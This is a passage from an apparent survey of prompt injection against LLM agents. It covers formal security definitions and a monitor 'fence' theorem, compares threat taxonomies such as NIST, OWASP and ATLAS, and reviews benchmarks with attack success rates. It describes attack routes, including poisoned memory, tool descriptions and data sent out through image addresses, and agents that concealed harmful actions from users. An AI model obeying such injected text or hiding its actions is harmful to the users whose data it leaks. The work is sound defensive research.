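Both versions reject agents that people want. The employee expects the supplier's email to affect the reply, but integrity noninterference forbids this if the reply is supposed to be trusted. Dongol (2026), in *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, gives the example of a calendar assistant that answers meeting requests with the user's availability. The assistant works correctly but fails the confidentiality version, because anybody who asks for a meeting learns something private. Costa and colleagues similarly point out that an agent that had read anything confidential could no longer use any tool with publicly visible effects.

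Explicit secrecy covers data copied into a tool call but not what an outsider can infer from the agent's choices, so it is weaker than a property that covers both. Suppose an injection makes the assistant reply "yes" if the employee's notes mention a merger and "no" if they don't. Neither word is secret, so explicit secrecy permits the reply, but an attacker who sees it learns whether the notes mention a merger.

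Another way to weaken noninterference is to list exceptions. Garby and colleagues provide an "endorse" command that lets a developer mark an untrusted value as trusted. They proved that using it weakens the integrity guarantee but not the confidentiality guarantee. *AgentSecBench* (2026) similarly defines noninterference "with permitted leakage". Dongol objects to exceptions for releasing data because somebody has to write them for each task. These exceptions also describe what the agent may release, not what an injection adds.

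### Comparison with an agent that never obeys

Dongol's alternative is relative security, an idea from research on processors that leak data while predicting which instructions come next. Dongol applies it to agents that work from a fixed plan. A trusted planner reads the user's request and writes the plan before the agent reads any outside text. The model then carries out the steps that need a model, such as summarising an email, and a program called a monitor allows or refuses each tool call.

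Relative security compares a real agent, which may follow instructions it finds in an email, with a reference agent that has the same plan and monitor but whose model never follows instructions in outside text. The real agent is relatively secure if an attacker can't use it to tell apart any secrets that they couldn't tell apart using the reference agent.

For a run r, let Sec(r) be the user's secrets, Act(r) what the attacker wrote and Obs(r) what the attacker saw. Two runs r₁ and r₂ leak the pair of secrets (σ₁, σ₂) if

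Sec(r₁) = σ₁, Sec(r₂) = σ₂, Act(r₁) = Act(r₂) and Obs(r₁) ≠ Obs(r₂).

The attacker did the same thing in both runs and saw something different because the secrets differed. The agent is relatively secure if, for every pair it leaks, the reference agent also has two runs that leak that pair. The reference runs must start from the same stored data and trusted inputs. The attacker's text may be different in the reference runs, but it must be the same in both.

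The calendar assistant passes because of that last allowance. In the example Dongol calls Meeting Reply, the attacker's email tells the agent to send the calendar, without requesting a meeting, and the agent obeys. If the user is free on Tuesday in one run and on Thursday in the other, the attacker can tell the two runs apart. The reference agent would ignore that email, but it would answer a genuine meeting request and reveal the same difference. The agent is therefore relatively secure, because the injection gave the attacker nothing that a genuine request wouldn't have.

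In Reset Code, the agent also has access to a private reset code, and the injection also includes a request for it. The attacker can now distinguish two runs with different codes. No email would make the reference agent send the code, so this is a real leak and the agent fails. The favourable verdict on Meeting Reply therefore applies only to the injection in that example.

Every verdict of this kind depends on three choices about the attacker, which Dongol calls axes.

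**Observation** is what the attacker sees. At the first level, the attacker sees the content and order of the messages that reach them. At the second level, they also see when each step happens, and some attackers can also see which requests the monitor refused. The choice of level can change the verdict on whether a system is secure. In one example, the user approves the exact wording of a reply, and an injection tries to send a private note instead. The monitor lets the note through only if it matches the approved reply word for word. An attacker who sees only messages receives the same reply either way. But when the note matches, the reply leaves one step early, so an attacker who sees the timing learns what the note contains.

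**Control of the model** is the extent to which the attacker decides what the model obeys. Dongol lets the attacker choose which texts the model treats as instructions and when it acts on them, without modeling persuasive wording. A security proof that covers all these choices also covers payloads that nobody has written yet, whatever their length or technique. This approach is pessimistic, since a proven leak may require a model more obedient than any real one.

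**Injection** occurs when the model follows an attacker's instructions. The model may then make a single tool call or run a whole series of steps. If a separate model reads the outside text and only answers questions about it, an injection can only make those answers wrong. An injected series of steps can leak data without making a tool call of its own, by overwriting a value that the plan later sends in a message the user asked for.

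### The fence theorem

A fence is a rule in the monitor that withdraws a set of tools as soon as the agent first reads untrusted text. Dongol proved that a fence makes every plan relatively secure, under these conditions:

- The injected instructions call only tools that the fence withdraws.
- Nothing gives those tools back later in the run.
- Each injection is a single tool call.
- The model obeys on a schedule fixed in advance, so the timing doesn't depend on a secret or on what the monitor refuses.
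- The attacker sees the content and order of messages, but not their timing or the refused calls.
- The run eventually ends.

For an agent that may run forever, the theorem also requires that the model eventually stop obeying and return to the plan. Dongol used Isabelle/HOL, a program that verifies proofs, to check all of this and the verdicts on 25 small example agents.

When the model follows an injected instruction, the monitor blocks the call and nothing changes that the attacker can see. Meanwhile, the reference agent waits. Both agents then take the next step of the plan, so the attacker sees the same messages from each.

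The fence has to come at or before the first untrusted read. If an agent reads the attacker's email, looks up a secret, and only then gives up its email tool, an injected call can send the secret out before the tool is removed. Putting the fence just before the lookup isn't enough either, because the agent may already hold private data from an earlier session.

A fence would stop the office assistant from sending email, using the web or running commands when it opens the supplier's email. The assistant could still draft the reply the employee asked for, but it couldn't send it or look anything up online. The theorem doesn't measure this loss, because the reference agent has the same fence. A monitor that refuses every call also counts as relatively secure, so the company has to test separately whether the assistant can still do its work.

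A tester should also check the theorem's assumptions about the software. All tool calls and all reads of outside text must go through the monitor. Showing a draft to the employee must not load an image from the attacker's server. Outsiders must not be able to write to any input that counts as trusted, which rules out a calendar that accepts invitations from anyone.

Saved notes can easily break these assumptions. Dongol models a reported attack on ChatGPT in which a web page got the system to save an instruction in its long-term memory. In the model, the fence withdraws the image-loading tool once the agent reads a web page, and each new session restores it. The monitor doesn't treat the saved instruction as outside text, so when the next session loads the instruction, the tool stays available and the agent uses it to send the user's messages to the attacker inside an image address. The fix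 is to treat loading the memory as an untrusted read, which withdraws the tool again. The office assistant's notes are marked for the same reason.

### Where the definition gives odd answers

Relative security compares which secrets an attacker can tell apart, but not how much effort that takes. Suppose an assistant will tell anyone whether a guess at a four-digit door code is right, and an injection makes it send the whole code. The reference agent also lets an attacker tell any two codes apart, because a guess at one of them gets a different answer depending on which is correct. The injection therefore doesn't violate the definition, even though finding the code by guessing could take thousands of emails and the injection takes one.

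Dongol gives a stricter version, uniform relative security, that fixes the reference agent's email before anyone looks at the secrets. The door-code agent fails it because a single guess rarely distinguishes two codes. The fence theorem also holds for this version.

Taking away a tool can also turn a secure agent into an insecure one. For example, a plan might email a report to the attacker by design, while an injection puts the same report into a web address. The reference agent reveals the report too, so the agent is secure under the definition. If the company withdraws the email tool from both agents, the reference agent no longer reveals anything, and the unchanged injection now counts as a leak. Combining the abilities of two secure agents can also produce an insecure one. In Dongol's example of an email summariser, an agent that can only read email and an agent that can only fetch web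 pages are each secure, but an agent that can do both leaks.

### What the theory leaves out

The theory covers only leaks of information to the attacker. Its definition excludes injections that delete files or put a false bank account in a reply to the supplier's accountant, which can do serious harm without revealing anything. It also excludes systems of several agents, so it doesn't cover the office assistant's research agent.

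Dongol's model also excludes tools whose reply depends on the query, because the attacker's texts are fixed before the run and the agent reads them one after another. An attacker who runs a search engine or a malicious MCP server would see the query, which may already contain private data, and could then choose the reply.

Dongol also lists tool poisoning as out of scope, citing the attack by Shi and colleagues on how agents choose tools. An appendix does cover a simplified form of the other kind of tool poisoning, in which a server hides an instruction in a tool description. In that case, the agent reads all tool descriptions as untrusted text when the session starts, so the fence closes immediately and leaves only the user's own way of sending email. A fence that withdraws only the malicious server's tools fails, because the hidden instruction can make the agent send the data through an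 honest server.

The fence theorem does not cover agents whose model chooses each call as it goes. This is the most important exclusion for the office assistant, which works this way. Such an agent has no plan fixed before it reads the first email, so there is no reference agent to compare it with. The company would have to rebuild the assistant around a fixed plan before the theorem could apply.

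## How do the published threat taxonomies differ?

A specification like the one for the inbox describes one attacker against one product. Security teams also need shared categories for reporting attacks, checking products against known risks, and finding out which attacks researchers have studied. Standards bodies, industry groups and academics have all published such categories, often with different names for the same attack.

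Six attacks on the office assistant illustrate how the taxonomies differ. In each, an outsider's text gets the assistant to email the outsider a private file, and only the route changes.

1. The outsider submits a support ticket that contains the instruction, and the company adds it to the shared index.
2. The publisher of a connected tool hides the instruction in the tool's description.
3. The employee adds the assistant to a group chat, and a stranger in the chat asks for the file.
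4. An email leads the assistant to save a false note that such files should go to the outsider's address, and the assistant acts on it weeks later.
5. The company's own research agent reads a malicious web page and repeats its instruction to the assistant.
6. The outsider posts the instruction as a review on a shopping site that the assistant reads.

### By the attacker's aim

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) is the taxonomy of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It first sorts attacks on generative AI by what the attacker wants. The attacker may want to disrupt the service (availability), make the system serve the attacker's purposes (integrity), obtain restricted information (privacy), or get around the owner's limits on use (misuse). It then sorts them by the capability they require:

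- **Training data control:** adding or changing some of the data that developers train the model on.
- **Query access:** sending the model queries.
- **Resource control:** changing documents, web pages or other material that the model reads while it runs.
- **Model control:** changing the model's parameters.

All six attacks steal a file, so they count as privacy attacks, and only the capability the attacker needs can distinguish them. Indirect prompt injection requires resource control, while a direct attack requires query access and an attacker who is the system's primary user.

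The review and the support ticket are clearly indirect injections, because the assistant reads both while it runs. The group chat is harder to classify because the stranger has query access, meaning they can send the assistant messages, but is not its primary user.

NIST has no separate attack class for saved notes or messages between agents. The nearest match for both is again indirect injection, since NIST describes how an agent's outputs return to its context and how hostile text there can take over the agent. Tool descriptions fit the taxonomy less well, because NIST mentions third-party plugins among its supply-chain risks, but the attacks it describes there are poisoned training data and poisoned models, not hidden instructions in tool descriptions.

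### By risk

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation, publishes lists of ten risks for developers to check. In August, OWASP (2026) released the current edition of its list for large language model (LLM) applications, the *Top 10 for LLM Applications*.

The ten entries describe different kinds of things. Prompt injection (LLM01) is a way to start an attack, sensitive information disclosure (LLM02) is a possible result of one, and vector and embedding weaknesses (LLM09) concern one component, the store that a retrieval tool searches. The poisoned support ticket matches all three. This overlap makes the list a poor basis for counting attacks, but it is harmless in a checklist, where checking something twice is better than missing it.

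LLM01 is also very broad. *OWASP LLM Top 10*, a summary by the software vendor Respan, lists retrieved content, tool output, images, audio, the model's intermediate reasoning and persistent memory as ways the input can arrive. HackerDNA's *OWASP LLM Top 10 (2026)* also mentions wiki pages and issue titles. All six attacks could therefore go under LLM01, and someone reading a report that gives only this label would not know which input to fix.

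The list is not ordered by how often attacks happen. Practitioners ranked prompt injection first for the third year in a row despite relatively few recorded incidents, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*.

OWASP's category numbers also change between editions, so they are ambiguous when cited without a year. The 2026 edition kept all ten categories from 2025 but reordered eight of them, according to Real Python's *OWASP LLM Top 10*. LLM03 meant supply-chain vulnerabilities in 2025 and now means excessive agency, the risk from giving a model too much power to act. Chu's survey, published this year, still uses LLM07 for insecure plugin design, a category from an older edition, although LLM07 now means misinformation.

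OWASP has a separate list for agents, which Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario (2025) introduced in *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*. Four of its entries matter most for the six attacks:

- **ASI01, Agent Goal Hijack:** an attacker changes what the agent is trying to do.
- **ASI04, Agentic Supply Chain Vulnerabilities:** a component from a third party is malicious or compromised. Snyk's *Agentic supply chain vulnerabilities* includes tool definitions and registries of agents among these components.
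- **ASI06, Memory & Context Poisoning:** an attacker corrupts what the agent stores or retrieves. The security firm Lasso Security counts both long-term memory and retrieval systems here.
- **ASI07, Insecure Inter-Agent Communication:** an attacker forges or intercepts messages between agents.

This list separates the inputs much better than LLM01 does, but its entries also overlap. In a version of the list by the testing company LatticeFlow AI, ASI01 includes deceptive tool outputs, forged messages between agents and poisoned external data, so a forged message falls under both ASI01 and ASI07.

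In its examples, OWASP classifies some attacks by their result and others by their route. Sotiropoulos and colleagues put EchoLeak under ASI01, although it would also fit ASI06 because the malicious email reached Copilot through a search. They put the attack on Amazon Q, Amazon's coding assistant, under ASI02 (Tool Misuse) because the agent used legitimate tools destructively. But the attacker's text got in through a tampered code editor extension, so a company trying to prevent a repeat would need to look at ASI04.

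### By step

MITRE, an American non-profit, maintains ATLAS, a catalogue of techniques that attackers use against AI systems. Each technique is one step in an attack. In LLM Prompt Self-Replication, for example, a planted prompt gets the model to reproduce it. Most attacks need several steps, so an incident report can list several techniques in order. A report on the saved note might list the email, the change to memory and the theft of the file as three steps. None of the six attacks therefore has a single place in ATLAS, so the comparison below leaves ATLAS out.

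Some published conversions between schemes contain errors. *SoK: The Attack Surface of Agentic AI* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) matches its categories to ATLAS and to OWASP's 2025 list. The numbers it gives for ATLAS, such as T1195 for supply-chain attacks, follow the format of ATT&CK, MITRE's older catalogue of conventional computer attacks, whereas ATLAS numbers begin with "AML". The paper also matches attacks on memory and on messages between agents to LLM02, sensitive information disclosure. Disclosure is only one possible result of these attacks, since an attacker can also use a poisoned note to redirect a payment without disclosing anything.

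### By payload

Wang and colleagues reviewed 37 papers on prompt injection attacks and sorted them mainly by how the attacker produces the payload. In 23 papers, the attacker relies on rules of thumb, most often a handwritten template. In the other 14, software searches for an effective payload, either by using the model's internal calculations or by trying variations and observing the response.

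They also record whether a person could notice the payload. It was visible in 10 papers and hidden in 27. Attackers hid payloads in strings of meaningless text, large amounts of ordinary content, encoded text and images.

The route is only a secondary label in this scheme, and it can be direct, indirect or supply-chain. The supply-chain label covers retrieval databases and training data. None of the three labels covers tool descriptions.

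The third label, supply chain, is also hard to apply. Wang and colleagues count 17 papers on direct injection and 20 on indirect injection, for a total of 37, which leaves none for the supply chain. Yet they discuss several attacks on training data and retrieval databases, and they cite one attack on an agent's memory as an example of both a supply-chain threat and indirect injection. Their totals for the three routes are therefore not a reliable measure of what researchers have studied, although their sorting by payload does not depend on these totals.

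### By part of the agent

Chu argues that labels such as "prompt injection" don't help a designer decide where to put a defence. His survey instead divides an agent into seven layers:

| Layer | What an attacker exploits |
|---|---|
| Foundation | The trained model |
| Cognitive | The model's planning and reasoning |
| Memory | Saved notes and retrieved documents |
| Tool execution | Tool outputs, and the actions that tools can take |
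| Multi-agent coordination | Trust between agents |
| Ecosystem | Tools, packages and models from outside suppliers |
| Governance | Logs and oversight |

Each attack also gets a time class based on how long the payload waits before doing harm. The payload may act at once, later in the same session, or in a later session. A fourth class covers payloads hidden in the model's weights or training data, and gradual changes in behaviour that have no distinct payload.

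Chu's threat model adds four properties of the attacker. **Position** can be external, semi-trusted (such as a malicious user) or in the supply chain. **Knowledge** ranges from seeing only inputs and outputs to having full access to the model. The **goal** can be to steal information, change behaviour or disrupt the service. **Persistence** is whether the attacker makes a single attempt or runs a campaign over many sessions.

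Chu supports the division into layers with a simple result. Suppose a defence d examines only the data in one layer, and an attack a puts its payload only in another layer whose data does not overlap with the first. Then

P(d raises an alarm | a) = P(d raises an alarm | no attack).

The defence receives the same input in both cases, so it can't tell them apart. This is why a filter on the employee's typed requests would miss an instruction in a tool description. But the conditions often don't hold in a real agent. A support ticket starts in the memory layer, but the assistant retrieves it into the same context as emails and web pages, and a filter that reads the whole context would examine all of them. Chu accepts that the result doesn't always hold for combined defences.

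The layers and time classes also show where research is thin. Chu placed 116 papers in the grid, some in more than one cell, for a total of 144 placements. Of these, 63 are for attacks that act at once and only 21 are for attacks that wait for a later session. Nine placements (6.3%) fall in both the top three layers and the two longest time classes. One person did all the sorting, so individual cells may be slightly wrong. The counts also measure what researchers published rather than how often attackers use each type of attack.

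Dehghantanha and Homayoun also sort by part of the system. For each of eight routes, they list the attacker's possible goals, the access that the attacker needs, the usual path of the attack and where its effects persist. Poisoning an index, for example, requires "corpus mutation access", meaning the ability to change the collection, and the effect stays in the index. They announce four kinds of attacker but describe five:

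- An outsider who uses the system like any other user.
- Someone who controls content that the agent may read.
- Someone who compromises a component the agent depends on.
- An insider or developer.
- Someone who has taken over a connected service.

*From Prompt Injections to Protocol Exploits* (Ferrag, Tihanyi and colleagues, 2025) covers more than thirty attack techniques in four groups: input manipulation, model compromise, system and privacy attacks, and protocol vulnerabilities. The last group contains attacks on MCP and on the standards agents use to communicate with each other.

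One published taxonomy groups together attacks that need very different access. It lists success rates from eight studies, ranging from at least 50% for indirect injections that adapt to a defence to 100% for a backdoor. A backdoor makes a model misbehave when it encounters a hidden trigger. The attacker has to tamper with the system in advance to plant one, while an injection attacker only has to write something that the agent reads, so an office assistant could easily be in more danger from injection despite its lower success rate.

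### The six attacks compared

The first table shows each attack's category in the official and industry schemes. If a scheme has no specific category for an attack, the table gives the nearest one.

| Attack | NIST | OWASP, LLM list (2026) | OWASP, agentic list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support ticket in the index | Indirect injection | LLM01 or LLM09 | ASI06, possibly ASI01 |
| Tool description | No clear place, though plugins count as supply chain | LLM01 or LLM04 (Supply Chain) | ASI04 |
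| Stranger in a group chat | Between direct and indirect | LLM01 | ASI01 |
| Saved note | No category, nearest is indirect injection | LLM01 | ASI06 |
| Message relayed by an honest agent | No category, nearest is indirect injection | No category, nearest is LLM01 | ASI01, because nobody forged a message |
| Review on a web page | Indirect injection | LLM01 | ASI01 |

The academic schemes spread the same attacks over more categories.

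| Attack | Wang and colleagues | Chu | Dehghantanha and Homayoun | Ferrag and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support ticket in the index | Supply-chain injection | Memory | RAG indexing, also supply chain | System and privacy |
| Tool description | No category | Ecosystem | Supply chain | Protocol |
| Stranger in a group chat | Direct or indirect | Tool execution | Prompt or content | Input manipulation |
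| Saved note | Indirect injection, also supply-chain | Memory | State or memory | Model compromise |
| Message relayed by an honest agent | No category, nearest is indirect injection | Multi-agent coordination | Multi-agent | Protocol |
| Review on a web page | Indirect injection | Tool execution | Prompt or content | Input manipulation |

The web review is the easiest to place, because every scheme has a category for instructions in outside content. Dehghantanha and Homayoun divide the six attacks most finely, into five categories if the ticket is classed under RAG indexing. Chu uses four categories, as do Ferrag and colleagues, but they group the attacks differently. Chu puts the ticket and the saved note together because the agent retrieves both from a store. Ferrag and colleagues put the saved note with attacks on the model itself, although the attacker changes no part of the model.

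### Is a retrieved document a supply-chain input?

Wang and colleagues call retrieval data "partially trusted". The label describes what researchers have assumed, since most of the work they reviewed treats such data as trusted and some considers attacks on it. NIST's label depends on when the system reads the text. The assistant reads both retrieved documents and web pages while it runs, so NIST classes an attack through either as an indirect injection.

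NIST's choice is safer for the office assistant, whose index contains contracts that only the legal team can edit and support tickets that any customer can write. The label "partially trusted" is wrong for both kinds of document, even if it might be a fair average for the whole index. A designer who relied on that label might check tickets less carefully than web pages, even though strangers can write both.

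The label "indirect injection" also doesn't show that a document in the index, unlike a web review, must first rank high enough to appear in the search results. A test report should therefore name the index as the input, whichever label it uses for the attack.

Planted documents that make false statements, such as those in *PoisonedRAG*, fit these taxonomies even less well. They give no instructions, so they aren't prompt injections in the usual sense. They aren't data poisoning in NIST's sense either, because that requires control of training data. According to Respan, OWASP's LLM01 covers input that changes the model's behaviour in ways the developer did not intend. But a model that repeats a false statement from a planted document is answering from the documents it retrieves, as its developer intended.

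The taxonomies also define "supply chain" differently. Chu uses the term for tools, packages and models that come from suppliers, while Dehghantanha and Homayoun add the documents that a retrieval tool searches. *Agentic AI as a Cybersecurity Attack Surface* (2026) applies it to almost everything an agent reads or calls while it runs. Its "data supply chain attacks" include text that affects the context only briefly, so even the web review would count as one. Two reports could therefore give very different numbers of supply-chain attacks for the same set of incidents.

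### Where an attack enters and where it ends up

The saved note starts as an email and later becomes part of the assistant's memory. A taxonomy organized by entry point would put it under email, while one organized by storage would put it under memory. Both are correct, but the company could respond to the first by stopping the assistant from saving instructions it finds in email, and to the second by checking saved notes before the assistant uses them.

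Chu illustrates the problem with a hypothetical customer-support agent. A customer sends a PDF receipt containing an instruction, in tiny text, to remember to approve the customer's refunds above $500 without checking them. The agent handles the request normally and saves the instruction in its summary. Six weeks later, it approves a fraudulent $2,000 refund. Both sessions look ordinary in the logs, the first as a support request and the second as a refund. An investigator who had only the second log might record a memory attack and never discover that the instruction came from a PDF.

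The relayed message raises a similar problem. Lasso Security describes ASI07 as a failure to authenticate, encrypt or validate messages, which lets attackers forge or intercept them. Dehghantanha and Homayoun say that multi-agent attacks usually depend on an open message channel or weak authentication. An attack needs neither weakness when the company's own research agent repeats what it read on a malicious page, so fixing both would not protect the assistant from the page's author.

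In the group chat, the schemes classify the stranger's request differently because they are based on the assumption that an agent has one user. The request looks like a direct injection if the harness gives every chat message the user role, but like an indirect one if the assistant fetches the messages with a tool, because the request then arrives as tool output. The stranger does the same thing in both cases, so a report should state which role the harness assigned to the message. It should also state whether the stranger was allowed to ask the assistant for anything, because some requests in a shared chat are legitimate.

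### Choosing a scheme

The schemes suit different jobs, and they differ in how much they record about the people who can write to an input.

| Scheme | What it records about the writer | Most useful for |
|---|---|---|
| NIST | That the attacker can change something the system reads | Defining terms and comparing attackers' aims and capabilities |
| OWASP, LLM list | Nothing in the categories themselves | A first checklist for any product that uses a language model |
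| OWASP, agentic list | Very little, although ASI04 implies an outside supplier | A risk list for an agent, and short labels for incidents |
| MITRE ATLAS | Mainly the attacker's steps | Incident reports about attacks with several steps |
| Wang and colleagues | A level of trust for each type of input | Choosing payloads for an experiment |
| Chu | Six kinds of actor and the layers each can attack | Finding layers without a defence, and gaps in research |
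| Dehghantanha and Homayoun | Five kinds of attacker and the access each route needs | Planning experiments on several inputs |
| Ferrag and colleagues | Nothing in the four groups | Finding research on a type of attack |

The schemes by Chu and by Dehghantanha and Homayoun come closest to recording who can write to an input. Chu's six actors are the developer, the operator, the user, other agents, suppliers and the environment, meaning everything else the agent reads. But "the environment" does not distinguish a reviewer who can fill in one text box from the owner of the whole site. Similarly, "corpus mutation access" covers both an administrator who can replace any document and a customer who can add one ticket. A company still has to work out for itself who can write to each input, and no scheme's categories cover all the other fields of a full specification, such as length limits and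 timing.

Dehghantanha and Homayoun also offer a measure that could help a tester decide what to try first. They draw the system as a graph and count the steps on the shortest path from any untrusted input to any action that requires special permission:

PED = min dist(u, π), over all untrusted inputs u and privileged actions π.

PED stands for privilege-escalation distance, and a higher value means more barriers. For the office assistant, the path from an email through the model to the email tool has two steps. Because the formula takes the minimum, the result would still be two even if the company added safeguards to every other input. Calculating the distance for each input separately is more informative. For example, the path from a web page through the research agent and the assistant to the email tool has three steps. Even then, the measure counts every step equally, although an attack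 may pass one step almost every time and another hardly ever.

The survey by Wang and colleagues shows why an experiment should vary the payload as well as the input. They found that software searched for the payload in 14 of their 37 attack papers, but that most tests of defences still used handwritten payloads. A tester who compares the inbox with the shared index should use both kinds in both places, because otherwise a difference that seems to come from the input may come from the payload.

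An incident report can combine labels from several schemes, as long as it also describes the attack's route in plain words. For the saved note, the report might record that anyone with the employee's address could have written the email, that the instruction was in the body, and that the assistant saved it as a preference and sent a private file three weeks later. It could then add LLM01:2026, ASI01 and ASI06 so that other people can find the report.

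## What do current benchmarks let the attacker control?

Most published attack success rates come from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks and attacks that researchers run on many models. A benchmark's designers decide what the attacker can write, know and see, and a different decision can change the success rate severalfold. Before applying a published rate to the office assistant's inbox, a tester should check whether the benchmark's attacker resembles a stranger who emails the employee.

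### The first benchmarks

In *Benchmarking and Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Language Models*, Yi, Kiciman and colleagues (2023) introduced BIPIA, the first benchmark for this kind of attack. They planted instructions at the start, middle or end of emails, news articles, tables and programming answers, then asked a model to summarise the text or answer a question about it. Software put the planted text straight into the prompt, with no agent involved, so delivery was certain. Anyone can send an email or post an answer on Stack Overflow, the source of the programming answers, but few outsiders can edit a news article. Articles and tables made up 78% of the test prompts, and emails only 13%. Attacks on GPT-4 succeeded 31% of the time overall and 15% of the time for emails.

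*InjecAgent* (Zhan, Liang and colleagues, 2024) moves the payload into tool outputs. It pairs 17 tools that return text an outsider might write with the same 62 harmful instructions, for 1,054 cases. The attacker fills one field that they could plausibly edit. In a list of doctor reviews, for example, this is the text of a review but not the reviewer's name or rating. The benchmark assumes that the agent has already called the right tool, so delivery is again certain. GPT-4 carried out the attack 24% of the time. Zhan and colleagues point out that a stranger can write a product review more easily than a note shared among a few people, but each tool contributes 62 cases however hard it is to reach.

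*AgentDojo* (2024) tests agents on multi-step tasks in simulated office, banking, travel and chat environments. According to *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026), its designers left placeholders for the attacker where untrusted text would naturally appear, such as the body of an email or the contents of a file. A stranger could write the email but would usually need a colleague's access to edit the file. The 2024 paper suggests limiting the length and format of payloads to make the attacker more realistic. It reports 629 attack cases, while the 2026 paper reports more than 900, so anyone comparing two AgentDojo scores should check which version each used.

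*Agent Security Bench (ASB)* (2024) covers four types of attack, so an average over all four does not describe any one attacker. WASP, a 2025 benchmark for web agents, lets the attacker write only in web pages, as a site's owner or someone who posts there could. Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026) object in *INFUSE* that WASP leaves out the files, configuration and command output that many agents also read.

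### A public competition over one slot

In all of these benchmarks, researchers wrote the payloads in advance. The Indirect Prompt Injection Arena instead invited the public to write them, with $40,000 in prizes. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 participants made 271,588 attempts against 13 models in three weeks. In 18 of the 41 scenarios, the agent used ordinary tools such as email, in 15 it worked on code, and in eight it operated a graphical interface through screenshots.

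The attacker always controls one fixed slot in one source. In one scenario, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails. The attacker writes the content of a single marketing email, aiming to make the assistant mark an important deadline email as read and leave it out of the summary. This control is close to that in the specification for the office assistant's inbox.

The participants knew much more than that specification allows. They could read the whole conversation up to the point where the agent receives the poisoned text, and could see which tools the agent had used so far, though not the full tool descriptions. They also knew the exact tool call they had to trigger, including details such as the ID of the deadline email. After each attempt, they saw the agent's response and could try again. Each scenario began with the poisoned text already in the agent's context, so the agent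 always read it.

In most scenarios, an attack succeeded only if the agent took the harmful action and its final message hid this from the user. A program checked the first condition, and a model checked the second. Attacks on Gemini 2.5 Pro met the first condition about 16% of the time, and about 53% of those also met the second, so the overall success rate was 8.5%.

Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest attack success rate of the 13 models, at 8.5%, and Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest, at 0.5%. These rates count all attempts, including early drafts that participants abandoned. Participants could try a payload and see the response before deciding whether to submit it for judging. They submitted 67,634 attacks, of which 8,648 passed, or 12.8% of submissions and 3.2% of attempts. At least one attack succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 in 13 of 37 scenarios (35%), and against Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37.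 (The final results leave out four scenarios from a trial round.) If an attacker can keep trying, the count by scenario is more useful than the rate per attempt, because one success is enough.

Dziemian and colleagues describe their rates as an upper bound on how vulnerable these agents are within a single turn, since real attackers usually know less. That is reasonable with respect to knowledge, but the rates average over beginners and experts, so a skilled attacker with the same knowledge would probably beat Claude Opus 4.5 more than once in 200 attempts. One template, which presented the conversation as a simulation, worked in 21 scenarios and against nine models with only small changes.

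Attacks succeeded more often with ordinary tools (4.8%) than in graphical interfaces (3.1%) or coding (2.5%). But attacks on Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded more often in graphical interfaces (16.2%) than with ordinary tools (8.9%). Three of the 13 models could not read images and skipped the graphical scenarios, so their overall rates cover a different mix of inputs from the others'.

After the competition, the team selected 2,679 successful attacks and ran them against all 13 models and two others. Claude Opus 4.5 again had the lowest attack success rate, now 2.5%. Gemini 2.5 Pro, previously the weakest model, had a rate of 45%, below Qwen3 VL 235B at 53% and Nova 1 Premier at 51%. Rates rose sharply because every attack in this set had already worked on at least one model. A benchmark built from past successes can therefore give a model a very different score than a record of every attempt, even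 when the attacker controls the same slots.

### Where a payload starts and how the agent meets it

INFUSE tests agents that work through a command line. Nguyen and colleagues wrote 40 tasks, such as fixing a bug or setting up a service, and 56 attacks, whose goals range from stealing login keys to installing a malicious package. The attacker plants text ahead of time, for example by contributing a README file to a public repository, but has no direct access to the system prompt, the user's request or the model's weights.

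The benchmark lists five places where the attacker can plant a payload (file names, file contents, configuration files, terminal output and archives). It separately lists twelve ways the agent can come across the payload, including opening a file, reading a log, receiving an error message and looking at a repository's metadata. The lists differ because text from one place can reach the agent by several routes. For example, an instruction in a file might enter the context when the agent opens the file or when another command prints a few lines of it. A filter that checks only opened files would miss the second case.

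Some of the five places are harder for outsiders to reach than others. Many people can propose a change to a public README. Another attack puts a fake security audit in the output of the agent's first command, with instructions to check some cloud login details before continuing. To write there, an outsider would have to influence a program that the agent runs, perhaps through an installed package. INFUSE supports four write modes, but 50 of the 56 attacks add text at the end of existing content, five add it at the beginning and one replaces the content. The results are therefore weak evidence about an attacker who controls a whole document.

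Across 19 models and 26,220 runs without a defence, a judging model counted an average of 19.6% of attacks as successful. A separate program, which checked for concrete evidence such as a stolen file or a changed login, counted 15.4%. The judging model may have missed some successes. In a sample that deliberately included many disputed runs, it missed 24 of the 60 attacks that human labellers counted as successful.

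The scores for individual models also need careful reading. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the lowest attack success rate, 3.2%, but many of its runs stopped early because they reached a spending limit, and Nguyen and colleagues warn against treating the figure as robustness. The program that looked for concrete evidence measured 11.4% for the same model. Gemma 3 12B faced 1,977 attacks and Gemini 3 Flash Preview only 94, yet the two count equally in the average. Success rates also varied widely by task, from 4.6% on an image-processing task to 51.6% on a technical-writing task, so a model that ran more of the vulnerable tasks would look worse for that reason alone.

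### Replaying old successes in a new harness

The main INFUSE results come from Mini-SWE-Agent, a simple harness in which the model issues one shell command per turn. INFUSE also replayed attacks in Claude Code and Codex, which give the model separate tools. Of 456 attacks that had succeeded in Mini-SWE-Agent, 102 (22.4%) succeeded again.

It would be easy to conclude that the new harnesses stop 78% of attacks. The experiment can't show this, because it replayed only earlier successes. Let r be the success rate in the old harness, t the share of old successes that work again in the new one, and u the share of old failures that succeed there. The success rate in the new harness is then

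r·t + (1 − r)·u.

With GPT-5.4, 15.0% of the attacks succeeded originally, and 16.0% of those also succeeded in Codex. The share of the original failures that would succeed in Codex was not measured. If none did, the overall success rate in Codex would be 2.4%. If 15% did, it would be about 15%, as before. Codex might therefore have made GPT-5.4 much safer, or it might only have changed which attacks worked.

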